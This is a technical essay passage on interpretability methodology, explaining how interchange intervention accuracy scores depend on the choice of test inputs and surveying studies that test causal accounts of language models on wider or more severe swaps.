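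Probabilities can also hide a difference when a researcher compares overall frequencies instead of individual cases. Suppose a network stores one bit, takes a second bit from the base input, and returns "true" when the two differ. If the second bit is true half the time, the network returns "true" half the time whichever value the stored bit has. A researcher who looked only at frequencies would conclude that the stored bit has no effect. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object to an earlier definition of abstraction because it lets the "right" distribution hide differences like this, and they replace it with definitions for models without probabilities. IIA avoids this problem because it compares outputs pair by pair, so an account in which the stored bit has no effect fails whenever base and source store different bits. IIA can still miss a difference if the distribution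 gives zero probability to the pairs that reveal it.

### Splitting the score into cells

To see where a score comes from, a researcher can sort the inputs into groups and then sort the pairs by the group of the base and the group of the source. With one variable to swap,

$$\mathrm{IIA}_P=\sum_{g,h}w_{gh}\,A_{gh}$$

where w_gh is the probability that the base comes from group g and the source from group h, and A_gh is the share of correct predictions in that cell. If the test draws bases and sources independently, w_gh is the share of g among the bases times the share of h among the sources.

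The agreement rates A_gh depend on the network, the account and the mix of inputs inside each cell, while the choice of test determines the weights w_gh. Once researchers know the agreement rates, they can calculate the score for a different mix of groups without rerunning the network, provided the mix inside each cell stays the same.

Asiaee uses the same idea to let researchers concentrate on suspected failures. They sample some swaps more often than the target distribution would, then multiply each result by the ratio of its target probability to its sampling probability. On average, the weighted results give the score under the target distribution. This works only if every swap with a positive target probability also has a positive sampling probability, because weighting can't make up for a cell without data.

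### A worked example

A convenient example is the formula "A and B, or C", which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate. They call the three statements o1, o2 and o3, so the correct output is "(o1 and o2) or o3". The calculation below is for an idealized network whose behavior is known exactly, though the trained network came close to it.

Suppose a site L in the network carries o3 and nothing else, and later layers combine it with "o1 and o2", which they get from elsewhere. A researcher tests a coarser account, in which L carries the final answer. After a swap at L, the network and the account give

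$$\text{network: } (o_1\wedge o_2)_{\text{base}}\vee (o_3)_{\text{source}}\qquad\quad \text{account: } (o_1\wedge o_2)_{\text{source}}\vee (o_3)_{\text{source}}$$

As in the earlier estimate for GPT-2 small, a swap fails exactly when o3 is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "o1 and o2".

We call an input settled if "o1 and o2" is true, because the answer is then true whatever o3 is. Otherwise the input is open, and o3 decides the answer. The chance that an input is settled is q. We assume that o3 is true half the time, independently of o1 and o2, and that the test draws the base and source inputs independently. If o1 and o2 are also each true half the time and independent of each other, q = 1/4, and the four cells are as follows.

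| Base | Source | Weight | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | 9/16 | 1 |
| open | settled | 3/16 | 0.5 |
| settled | open | 3/16 | 0.5 |
| settled | settled | 1/16 | 1 |

Take an open base and a settled source. The account always predicts "true", because the source's answer is true, but the network returns the source's o3, which is true half the time. With a settled base and an open source, the network always returns "true", while the account predicts the source's o3. Pairs that straddle the two groups therefore score 0.5, and pairs within a group score 1. For any q,

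$$\mathrm{IIA}=(1-q)^2+q^2+2q(1-q)\cdot\tfrac12=1-q(1-q)$$

For the same network, the score is 1 at q = 0, 0.8125 at q = 1/4, 0.75 at q = 1/2, and 1 again at q = 1.

The two perfect scores have different causes. At q = 0 every input is open, so the final answer and o3 are always equal, and the account is correct about these inputs. At q = 1 every input is settled, so the answer is always true and no swap at L can change it. The perfect score at q = 1 is therefore not evidence for the account.

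The groups conflict because, when o3 is false, L is in the same state for open and settled inputs, but the account assigns "false" to that state for an open input and "true" for a settled one. There is no such conflict within either group.

The example also shows that a score can change while the support stays the same. If o3 is true with probability r instead of one half, the score becomes 1 − 2(1 − r)q(1 − q). At q = 1/4 and r = 0.9 it is 0.9625. The same kinds of pairs can still occur, including the failures, but the failures are rarer because they need a source in which o3 is false.

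The score depends on how inputs are paired, even when the set of inputs is fixed. Suppose a researcher uses every input once as a base and once as a source, and a quarter of the inputs are settled. If she pairs settled inputs only with settled ones, the score is 1. If she pairs every settled input with an open one, in both roles, half of all pairs are mixed, and the score is 0.75 as long as she ignores o3 when choosing partners. If she also picks sources in which o3 is false for as many mixed pairs as possible, the score falls to 0.625.

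### Swaps that should change nothing

In many swaps, the account predicts that the output will not change. A site with no influence on the output passes all of these swaps, because swapping it leaves the base input's output unchanged. These swaps can therefore raise the score of an account that is wrong about the site.

At q = 1/4, an input's answer is true with probability 5/8. The account predicts a changed output when base and source have different answers, which happens in 30 of every 64 pairs. The network's output matches the prediction in 21 of these 30, an agreement of 0.70. Agreement is higher for swaps that should turn "false" into "true" (0.80) than for swaps that should turn "true" into "false" (0.60), because a settled base stays true whatever value enters L. Among the 34 pairs with matching answers, the prediction is right in 31, or about 0.91. Overall, the prediction is right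 in 52 of 64 pairs, which gives the 0.8125 found above.

The table below repeats the calculation for other values of q. The last column gives the score of the same account at a site with no influence on the output.

| q | IIA at L | Share of swaps that should change the output | Agreement on those swaps | IIA at a site with no influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
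| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3/4 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none to test | 1 |

The scores at q = 1/4 and q = 3/4 are equal, but the account predicts changes about half as well at q = 3/4. At q = 0.99 the score is 0.99, which is no better than a site with no influence would get, because nearly every input has the answer "true". The score is also 0.99 at q = 0.01, but there the account is correct on about 99% of the swaps that should change the output.

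Geiger and colleagues already guarded against this in 2021. They call a pair impactful if the account predicts that the swap will change the output, and they calculated their success rates on impactful pairs only. When they searched for the largest group of inputs on which an account held, they required the group to contain at least one impactful pair. This requirement can greatly change which group is found. In the Boolean example at q = 3/4, the largest group in which every swap works consists of the settled inputs, 75% of the total, and the account predicts that no swap among them will change the output. With the requirement, the largest group is the open inputs, 25% of the total.

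Other researchers leave out uneventful swaps. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses only pairs for which the predicted output differs from the original, so that every swap's effect is observable in the model's behavior. A site with no influence then scores 0. But the restriction also removes some real failures. For example, o3 may be true in an open base and false in a settled source. Both inputs have the answer "true", so the account predicts "true", but the network switches to "false". At q = 1/4, a quarter of all failures are of this kind.

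Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged also test whether a site carries information it shouldn't. When Li and colleagues looked for the part of a language model's state that represents the language spoken in a city, they trained their alignment on swaps that should change the language and on swaps that should leave answers about the continent or time zone unchanged, in a ratio of 5 to 1. Another ratio would have favored a different alignment. Reporting agreement separately for the two kinds of swap avoids picking a ratio for the final score.

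### Why narrow tests favour coarse variables

The Boolean account passed when the test contained only open inputs, because on those inputs a distinction it had missed made no difference. This holds for any network. Let B be the set of bases and S the set of sources in a test. Call two states h and h′ of the site L equivalent if swapping in either one gives the same output on every base in the test:

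$$h\sim_B h' \iff N_{L\leftarrow h}(b)=N_{L\leftarrow h'}(b)\ \text{ for every } b\in B$$

The states that the sources produce at L fall into classes of equivalent states. A high-level variable that scores perfectly must give states from different classes different values. Otherwise, the account would predict the same output for two states that lead the network to different outputs on some base. One value per class is enough, because an account can list the output for each class and each base. The coarsest variable that passes the test therefore has as many values as there are classes.

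Removing bases or sources can never increase the number of equivalence classes. Each base sets a condition that two states must meet to be equivalent. With fewer conditions, equivalent states stay equivalent and others may become equivalent, so classes can merge but not split. Removing a source takes at most one state out of its class, which may empty the class but can't create a new one. Narrowing a test therefore either leaves the coarsest passing variable unchanged or makes it coarser.

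This construction applies causal feature learning to a site in a network. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) proposed the method for images, and *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) extends it to effects that nobody has defined in advance. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt average over hidden circumstances, whereas the definition above requires the same output on every base. In the network that compares two bits, averaging would put both states of the stored bit into one class if the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

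The 2015 paper simulates 100 neurons that respond to images. A horizontal bar triggers a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar triggers a 30-hertz rhythm with the same probability. The researchers used 10,000 images, split equally among horizontal bar only, vertical bar only, both and neither, and their method recovered four classes of images. It could have found only two if they had left out every image with a vertical bar. They could balance the images because they had built the simulation and knew which features mattered. For real experiments, where nobody knows this, they recommend using as broad a class of stimuli as is reasonable.

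A variant of the addition network separates the effect of removing sources from the effect of removing bases. Suppose the network receives three digits, x, y and z, and answers whether they add up to at least 10. Site L1 carries x + y, which comes from the source, and z comes from the base.

| z in the bases | x + y in the sources | Classes | Coarsest variable that scores perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
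| 0 to 9 | 0 to 18 | 11 | the exact sum up to 9, and "10 or more" |
| 0 and 5 | 0 to 18 | 3 | "below 5", "5 to 9", "10 or more" |
| 0 only | 0 to 18 | 2 | "below 10", "10 or more" |
| 0 to 9 | 3 and 12 only | 2 | "small", "large" |
| 0 only | 3 and 8 only | 1 | a constant |

With fewer sources, the test covers fewer realizers, meaning the different sums that count as the same value of the variable. In the fourth row, the variable passes with all ten values of z, but the test has used only one sum for "small" and one for "large". If the researcher takes "small" to mean any sum below 8, then 7 is also small. With z = 5, a sum of 7 gives 12 and the answer "yes", while a sum of 3 gives 8 and the answer "no". "Small" therefore has no single effect on the answer, and only a new source could have revealed this.

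A test with fewer bases covers fewer background conditions. The test in the third row uses every sum. With z = 0, all 55 pairs of digits that add up to 9 or less lead to "no", so "below 10" has a determinate effect in that condition. With z = 5 it doesn't, because sums of 3 and 8 lead to different answers. The test already includes every source, so only a base with a different z can reveal this.

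How a researcher reads the output also matters. If the network returned the total instead of a yes or no, a single base would distinguish all 19 values of x + y. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) makes this dependence explicit by allowing two values to share a cluster as long as setting them has the same effects in terms of the high-level variables. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), the investigator declares at the start which answers a variable is about.

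The result concerns the coarsest variable that passes, so it doesn't imply that narrowing a test raises every account's score. In the Boolean example, a test with only settled bases and only open sources has a single class, because no swap has an effect, and a constant passes it. The account in which L carries the final answer scores 0.5 on that test, down from 0.8125 on the full mix at q = 1/4. But an account that scores perfectly on the wide test also scores perfectly on every narrower one. Researchers can also raise the score on purpose by restricting an account to the inputs it fits. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure a hypothesis's strength by how many inputs it explains using accounts with some inner structure, and report this alongside IIA. In GPT-2 small, they found a trade-off between strength and IIA.

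## What happens when accounts of real models are tested on wider inputs?

In the addition and Boolean examples, we can calculate how the score changes with the test inputs because the examples specify what the network does. For trained language models, researchers have to find out by experiment. They take an account that scores well on one set of inputs, add other kinds of input, and see whether the score falls. A fall can mean that the account lacks a variable, that it holds only for some inputs, or that the search for an alignment fitted peculiarities of its training pairs. The overall score doesn't show which of these caused the fall.

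### Looking up an item in a list

After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a language model can answer "Who loves pie?". Earlier studies explained this with a single variable, the list position of the group that contains the queried item. On this account, the model works out that pie is in the second group and returns the name from that group. The account predicted the results of swaps well on lists of two or three groups. Studies that used seven groups found the same variable, but it fitted less well.

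In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) extended the lists to 20 groups. They studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten kinds of list, such as who played which music on which instrument, and tested two of the models on all ten kinds and the rest on two.

Their swaps had to distinguish the position account from its rivals. If the base and the source contain the same list and differ only in the question, a swap can't do this, because the source's position, the name in its question and its answer all lead to the same item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore rearranged the list as well. In their example, the base list pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The source list pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question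 is what Ann loves. They copied the state at the last word of the source prompt, taken from the last layer before the model fetches its answer. The model's output after the swap shows what that state carried:

- "Jam" means it carried the position, since Ann is second in the source and Joe's jam is second in the base.
- "Ale" means it carried the name in the question, since Ann loves ale in the base. The paper calls this the lexical mechanism.
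- "Pie" means it carried a pointer to the source's answer, which the paper calls the reflexive mechanism.
- "Tea" means the swap had no effect.

With 20 groups, position determined the output almost by itself when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but it explained only about 20% of outputs when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers came from the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and most of the rest were items from groups close to the predicted position. The researchers repeated the test in two models for every length from 3 to 20, and position became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. A list of three has only one middle group, so a test on short lists could hardly have revealed the problem.

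The word "pie" in this test has two possible explanations, because the copied state could contain either a pointer to the answer or the answer itself. To tell which, the researchers changed the source so that its answer was "cod". A copied answer would make the model return "cod", but a copied pointer would not, because "cod" isn't in the base list. The model didn't return "cod" when they swapped the state at the original layer, but it did when they swapped it one layer later. The earlier state therefore held a pointer, and the later one held the answer.

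Their fuller account has all three variables. It gives the item in group i a score

$$Y_i = w_{P}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_L[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_R[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

and converts the scores into probabilities. Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the position, the name in the question and the pointer lead to. The first term is a bell curve around the position, whose width σ can vary along the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group. To fit the weights, the researchers ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three groups and used 70% of the combinations, keeping the rest for validation and testing.

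The similarity between the account's probabilities and the model's is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. The score measures the whole distribution over answers and isn't an IIA. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on the music lists, split by which of the three items in a group the question asks for.

| Account | Asks for first item | Asks for second item | Asks for third item |
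|---|---|---|---|
| Position, all weight on one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Position, spread over nearby groups | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Spread position and pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Spread position and name in question | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The original account does no better than treating all groups as equally likely, because it puts all its weight on a single group and is often slightly wrong. Spreading the weight over neighbouring groups fixes much of this. The other two variables account for the rest of the improvement, and which of them matters depends on the question. The model reads from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea" its state at "Tim" can't yet contain "tea". Answering a question that asks for the first item therefore requires the pointer.

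The wider test revealed two missing variables and showed that the position variable is blurred. The fuller account also has limits. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, the pattern stayed the same through a tenfold increase in length. But with 10,000 words or word pieces of filler, position carried almost no information in the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the name in the question had less influence.

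*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) explains part of the blur. It finds that the position variable counts facts in order of mention, and that its values are closer together in the middle of a list. The right account also depends on how a model was trained. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applies the same kind of swap to prompts with up to eight objects. A model trained only on text relied on position, while one also trained on images mainly matched the content of the question, a method that should work equally well on longer lists.

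### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw where the position account failed because they plotted the results by position. Researchers often don't know which property of the inputs to plot. Li and colleagues propose a method that uses the swaps themselves to find the boundary between inputs where an account holds and inputs where it fails.

In one method, researchers keep only inputs the model answers correctly, choose an alignment, and run swaps between every two inputs in a sample. They then draw a graph in which each input is a point. A line joins two inputs if the swap gives the predicted result in both directions, for every variable in the account. If a line joins every pair in a group, the account is exactly right for swaps within that group.

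In 2021, Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest fully connected group in this graph. A single failed swap keeps an input out of such a group, and finding the largest one is computationally hard. Li and colleagues accept groups that have at least 98% of all possible lines. Their search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most lines. It repeatedly adds the input that keeps the group densest, and stops when any addition would take the group below 98%. They keep the largest group, remove it from the graph and search again. Finally, they train a classifier to sort inputs that weren't in the graph into these groups.

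Li and colleagues used this search to split the inputs for the formula "A and B, or C" by whether "A and B" is true. They did this at the site in GPT-2 small where the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. As in the idealized calculation, only the inputs where "A and B" is false meaningfully test the account.

The researchers concluded that the account needed "A and B" as a separate variable. They searched for it and found one site where it fitted almost perfectly and an earlier site where it fitted partly. When they sorted the inputs at the earlier site, they again got two groups, and A was false throughout the main one, so they split "A and B" into A and B. They had now recovered the whole formula from an account that contained only the final answer. They could also reject the formula "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answer on every input but has different intermediate steps.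 In this experiment the partial score came from missing variables, which the researchers could identify from the groups.

The second experiment returns to the position account, testing it in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on lists of ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer". The model answers over 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers swapped its whole state at the last word in layer 15 between prompts, using 512 prompts, and drew a line between two prompts when the swap succeeded in both directions. Only 24% of the pairs were joined, which means that between 24% and 62% of the individual swaps succeeded.

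The dense group consisted mainly of questions about groups 0, 1, 2 and 9, the first three and the last. The search had thus found the same weakness in the middle of the list without any instruction to look at position. A classifier that used only the position of the queried group then picked out inputs on which the account had an IIA of 90%, with 81% of pairs succeeding in both directions. Another classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a state as a long list of features of which only a few are active. On the inputs it picked out, the IIA was 98%, and 97% of pairs succeeded in both directions.

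The account has not changed. Its score rose because the researchers now apply it only to the inputs it fits, about four in ten if the questions are spread evenly. A classifier can also raise the score by accepting fewer inputs, so we can't compare the 90% with the 98% without knowing what share of inputs each classifier accepts. Still, this is a reasonable example of an account with a limited domain. Within that domain, swaps between the first, second, third and last groups change the answer, as they should.

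**The languages of cities.** The third experiment uses a task from *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that try to find where a model stores one fact about a thing separately from other facts about it. For a city, these facts include its country, continent and language. If a researcher copies the language from Paris into a prompt about San Francisco, the model's answer for the city's language should become French, but its answer for the continent should still be North America. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for several interpretability tasks, describes this task as a causal model with a variable for each of three attributes and another for which attribute the prompt asks about. Half of its base prompts ask about the swapped attribute, which balances swaps that should change the answer with swaps that shouldn't. Copying the whole state fails this test because it transfers all the facts at once.

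In *RAVEL*, a version of DAS that trains on both kinds of swap gave the best results on Llama2-7B. Li and colleagues used this method to look for the language variable in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. The IIA on held-out inputs was only 14.3%, and a line joined about 10% of the pairs. The search found two dense groups, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. The other cities had a very low score.

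This doesn't show that the alignment is right for English and Spanish. Within a group of English-speaking cities, every source and every base has the value "English", so even a site with no influence on the answer would pass. Swaps between languages are more informative, and most of them failed. Li and colleagues also don't regard the result as a success. They think training the alignment to leave other attributes alone made it lose the finer information that distinguishes languages. The classifier's 90% accuracy at predicting the groups doesn't support the variable either, since a classifier that recognizes English-speaking cities would do well whether or not the alignment was right.

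The dense groups in the list and city experiments both score 98% but support very different conclusions. The search for dense groups rewards predictions of no change as much as correct predictions of change, so someone has to check which kind each group contains.

### Combining accounts that each fit some inputs

Restricting an account to the inputs it fits leaves the other inputs unexplained. Pîslar and colleagues combine accounts into one hypothesis by assigning different inputs to each. In their example, which sums the numbers x, y and z, x and y are added first when x is at most 3, y and z are added first when x is from 4 to 6, and otherwise the whole sum is computed in one step. For an input not assigned to any account, either all the accounts' variables are switched off or the input goes to the trivial account, whose only inner variable is the final answer. The share of inputs assigned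 to nontrivial accounts is the combined hypothesis's strength, or coverage.

To assign inputs to accounts, the researchers run each account's swaps in both directions between every two inputs. Each pair gets a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether neither, one or both directions succeed. For each account, they then build a group of inputs, starting with the best connected and adding more as long as the average weight stays at or above a chosen IIA. They assign the largest group to its account and repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

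The experiments used thresholds of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80% for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In layer 7 of the GPT-2 small model that adds three numbers, combinations of accounts covered more inputs than single accounts at the strict thresholds, but not at 80%. A second experiment used a task with only 64 inputs, logical expressions such as "not (not true and false)". The network could evaluate the inner expression first and then apply the outer "not", or it could first move the outer "not" inside by De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (P and Q)" into "not P or not Q". In layer 10, at 100% IIA, single accounts covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%, or about 56 of the 64. At 80%, every account and combination covered all the inputs.

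A researcher can therefore claim all 64 inputs and accept that up to a fifth of the swaps fail, or insist on perfect swaps and leave between an eighth and a quarter of the inputs without an explanation. The coverage figure doesn't show that the threshold ignores swaps between inputs assigned to different accounts. The search also uses the results of the swaps to group the inputs, and it produces only a list of inputs. A rule, such as "when x is at most 3", would be a more informative hypothesis because other people could check it on new cases.

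The mechanisms that different accounts describe can also act together on the same input, as in the position-weighted mixture for lists. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found this in a pronoun task in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. A text refers to a technician as "they" and a customer as "she", then leaves a gap for the model to fill with a pronoun for the technician. In one account, the model retrieves the pronoun that the text used for the technician ("they"). In another, it repeats the most recent pronoun ("she"). In a third, it uses the pronoun stereotypically associated with the job ("he").

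On a mixed set of examples, the retrieval account and the recency account both reached an IIA of 1.00 in Gemma-2-9B, and the stereotype account reached 0.90. The accounts make different predictions for the example above, so they can't all be complete descriptions, but they can all score highly if the mixed set contains many swaps for which they predict the same pronoun. Trinley and colleagues therefore built three sets of 14,400 examples. In each set, two of the accounts predict the same pronoun for the source and the third predicts a different one.

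With alignments retrained on each set, the retrieval account scored between 0.52 and 0.60 in Gemma-2-9B, while the recency account scored 1.00 on one set and 0.70 and 0.55 on the others. The researchers then froze the alignments and tested them across the sets. The frozen recency alignment scored 0.99 on the set designed to isolate recency, 0.12 on a second and 0.00 on the third. The same alignment could therefore score almost perfectly on one set and fail completely on another, within the same task and model. Across the six models compared, the retrieval and stereotype alignments tended to succeed and fail together, so the tests didn't clearly separate them.

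No single account was enough, so the researchers fitted a mixture of all three to each of ten models. Its similarity to the models' actual probabilities for "he", "she" and "they" was between 0.915 and 0.995. These scores are close to the 0.95 in the list experiment, but this task is easier to fit. Without both the recency and stereotype terms, the similarity was still at least 0.86 in nine of the ten models. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, removing the retrieval term raised the similarity from 0.953 to 0.975. The mixture improves on single accounts in most models, which supports the conclusion that several mechanisms are active at once, but it is weaker evidence that these are exactly the right three. The test also uses texts with at most one sentence about another person, although the original data set has up to five.

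### A variable that is too coarse

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that a narrow test hid a distinction in a trained model. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for an "output month" variable at the last word of the prompt. After layer 18, the variable's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100%.

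By this point, the network may have computed "February", or it may have computed only the sum 8 + 6 = 14 and left the conversion to February for later layers. The months task includes offsets of up to 24 months, so the sums 2, 14 and 26 can all stand for February. If the later layers convert these sums to the same month, no swap between two months questions can distinguish them.

The researchers needed a different kind of base, so they used ordinary additions of the form "a+b=". When they copied the state from the August question into an addition prompt, the model tended to return 14 rather than 2 or "February". Over the whole experiment, it returned the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of swaps, and it never returned a month. States from questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers. In the reverse direction, copying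 the state from "6+8=" into a months question made the model answer "February", and for months such swaps succeeded about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly.

These results also held for weekdays and hours. They show that "output month" was too coarse, because it grouped sums such as 9 and 21, which both stand for September. This did not lower the score on the months task, and "output month" still correctly describes those swaps. Only the wider set of base inputs showed that the network keeps the sum itself at that point in the network.

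The finer variable also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B often answers incorrectly when the offset is large, as in "Which month comes twenty months after October?" When the researchers copied the state from such failed questions into addition problems, the model returned the month question's correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of swaps. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

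For swaps between the two tasks, the researchers copied both the subspace that DAS had found for months and the one it had found for addition. The experiment therefore shows that the network's state at this point contains the sum, but not that the months subspace alone contains all of it.

### Alignments that fail on new inputs

Sometimes the alignment is at fault rather than the account, because the search has overfitted its training pairs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked for this in *Interpretability at Scale*, one of the first applications of DAS to a large language model. They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Their prompts told it to answer "yes" if a price lay between two limits and "no" otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time.

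The researchers compared four accounts. One has a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit, and another adds a variable for whether it is below the upper limit. A third computes how far the price is from the middle of the range, and a fourth stores the range as a single unit. All four would solve the task perfectly. The researchers used a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap, and they recorded the best IIA over the layers and word positions they searched. They then tested whether the good alignments still held after changes to the prompt that should not affect the account.

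| Account or check | Task accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Lower and upper limit | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Distance from the middle | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Range as a single unit | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Lower limit, one fixed price range | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Same alignment, a new price range | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both limits, irrelevant text added before the prompt | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Both limits, "True" and "False" as the answers | 0.84 | 0.83 |

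A random rotation gave about 0.50 for the accounts with limits and about 0.60 for the other two, so 0.70 is a much weaker result than it looks. Changing the price range is the most informative check. The researchers trained an alignment on prompts with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 and tested it on limits of $2.51 and $5.51. In the training prompts, "above the lower limit" and "above $5.49" mean the same thing. In the new prompts they differ, because a price of $4 is above the lower limit but below $5.49. The score didn't fall, which favours "above the lower limit", the variable in the account.

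Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task at all. At some word positions, the search found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, about the score from always giving the most frequent answer (66%). These alignments raised the probability of "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. The search could also find alignments that raised the probability of "dog" and "give". The IIA of the random network's alignment fell to 0% on every one of the changed prompts, which showed an overfitting problem that could have been missed with a single score.

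An overfitted alignment does well on the pairs it learned from and badly on others. If the score is already low on the pairs that researchers use to choose among alignments, they probably haven't found the variable at all. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an example from multi-digit addition, where the variable is the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column when the digits add up to 10 or more. Two versions of a model, from different stages of training, gave the predicted answer on 3.1% and 9.4% of the 256 pairs used for selection. On the 64 held-out pairs, the figures were 1.6% (one pair) and 12.5% (eight pairs). The alignment worked on neither set, so the wider test can't show that it holds only on a limited domain. The result also doesn't prove that the model lacks a carry variable, because, as Wu and colleagues point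 out, DAS can miss a variable that the network represents in a strongly non-linear way.

Alignments can generalize better when they are trained on a broader set of pairs. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) compares alignments trained on metaphors from one subject area with an alignment trained on all areas together. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pooled alignment had a higher IIA on held-out examples than the specialized ones, even though each specialized alignment was tested on its own area. The specialized alignments may have relied on features peculiar to their narrow training sets, but the pooled alignment may also have done better simply because its training set was larger.

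Testing on held-out inputs doesn't remove every error of this kind. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows mathematically that a learned alignment's inflated effect can have a part specific to the training inputs and a part common to all inputs. New inputs from the same distribution remove the specific part on average but leave the common part, such as a general push towards certain answers. In the paper's experiments, new sentence templates often didn't remove the common part either. A held-out score can therefore show that an alignment generalizes without showing that the effect it produces was part of the network's ordinary computation.

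## Can a test be too broad?

The experiments on lists, pronouns and calendars widened their tests by adding new kinds of input. Researchers can also widen a test on the same inputs by replacing more of the network's state in each swap. When an account fails on a new input, it is wrong about something the network does in ordinary use, so the researcher has to change the account or limit its domain. When it fails because a swap has scrambled the network's state, it is less clear that the account is at fault.

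### Swapping more of the state

Asiaee varied the severity of the swaps in a network that recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The network has two hidden layers of 512 units each and correctly classifies more than 98% of the test images. The high-level accounts are smaller networks that keep only some of the units in the second hidden layer. Variance-based pruning removes the units whose activations vary least across the training images, and random pruning removes units at random. Affine replacement merges units using weighted sums learned in training.

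Each trial uses a base image and a source image. Each retained unit takes its value from the source with probability p, independently of the other units. Asiaee makes the same swap in the full network and in the smaller one, and checks whether they predict the same digit. With 256 retained units, the swap replaces on average about 26 of them at p = 0.1 and 128 at p = 0.5.

| Units kept | Account | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Fidelity at p = 0.5 |
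|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Variance-based pruning | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| 256 | Affine replacement | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| 256 | Random pruning | 0.954 | 0.521 |
| 128 | Variance-based pruning | 0.917 | 0.493 |
| 128 | Affine replacement | 0.956 | 0.483 |
| 64 | Variance-based pruning | 0.633 | 0.364 |
| 64 | Affine replacement | 0.929 | 0.462 |

With 256 units, the mild test gives little reason to prefer variance-based pruning to affine replacement, but the two differ by 0.13 in the severe test. With 128 units, affine replacement leads in the mild test and trails by 0.010 in the severe one. That 0.010 gap is smaller than the margin of error, which is 0.046 at p = 0.5, so the severe test doesn't show which account is better at 128 units.

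A "smaller" network that keeps all 512 units is the original network, so no swap lowers its score, whatever p is. The other accounts lose fidelity because their differences from the original rarely affect the answer on real images but often affect it on mixtures of two images. Affine replacement loses more than variance-based pruning at all three sizes. This may be because merging works well when units rise and fall together, as they may on real images, and a swap breaks this pattern by taking some units from one image and some from another.

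The measure of disagreement also matters more when the swaps are severe. Asiaee compared three measures on one account: whether the two networks predict different digits, how far apart their probabilities for the ten digits are, and the distance between their outputs. For p up to 0.2, fidelity was between 0.94 and 0.99 on all three, and the differences were within the margin of error. At p = 0.5, fidelity was 0.674 on the first measure and 0.578 on the second, a gap too large to be due to chance.

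### States that no input produces

After a severe swap, half of the retained units might hold values from a picture of a 3 and the other half values from a picture of a 7. There may be no image that puts the layer in this state. An internal state is off-distribution if an intervention produces it but no ordinary input would.

Such states are hard to avoid. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the ordinary states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r, the source state is the rightmost point of the disc, and the base state is the top. Copying the first neuron's value from source to base gives a point r to the right of the centre and r above it. This point is √2 · r, or about 1.41r, from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. They prove that for every shape except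 a box with sides parallel to the swapped coordinates, some swap between two states in the shape gives a point outside it. In other words, swaps always stay within the ordinary states only if the range of each neuron doesn't depend on the value of the other.

They also measured the effect in trained networks for three common kinds of intervention, including the DAS swaps from the price experiment with Alpaca. In each case, the difference between the states after the intervention and ordinary states was larger than the difference between two samples of ordinary states.

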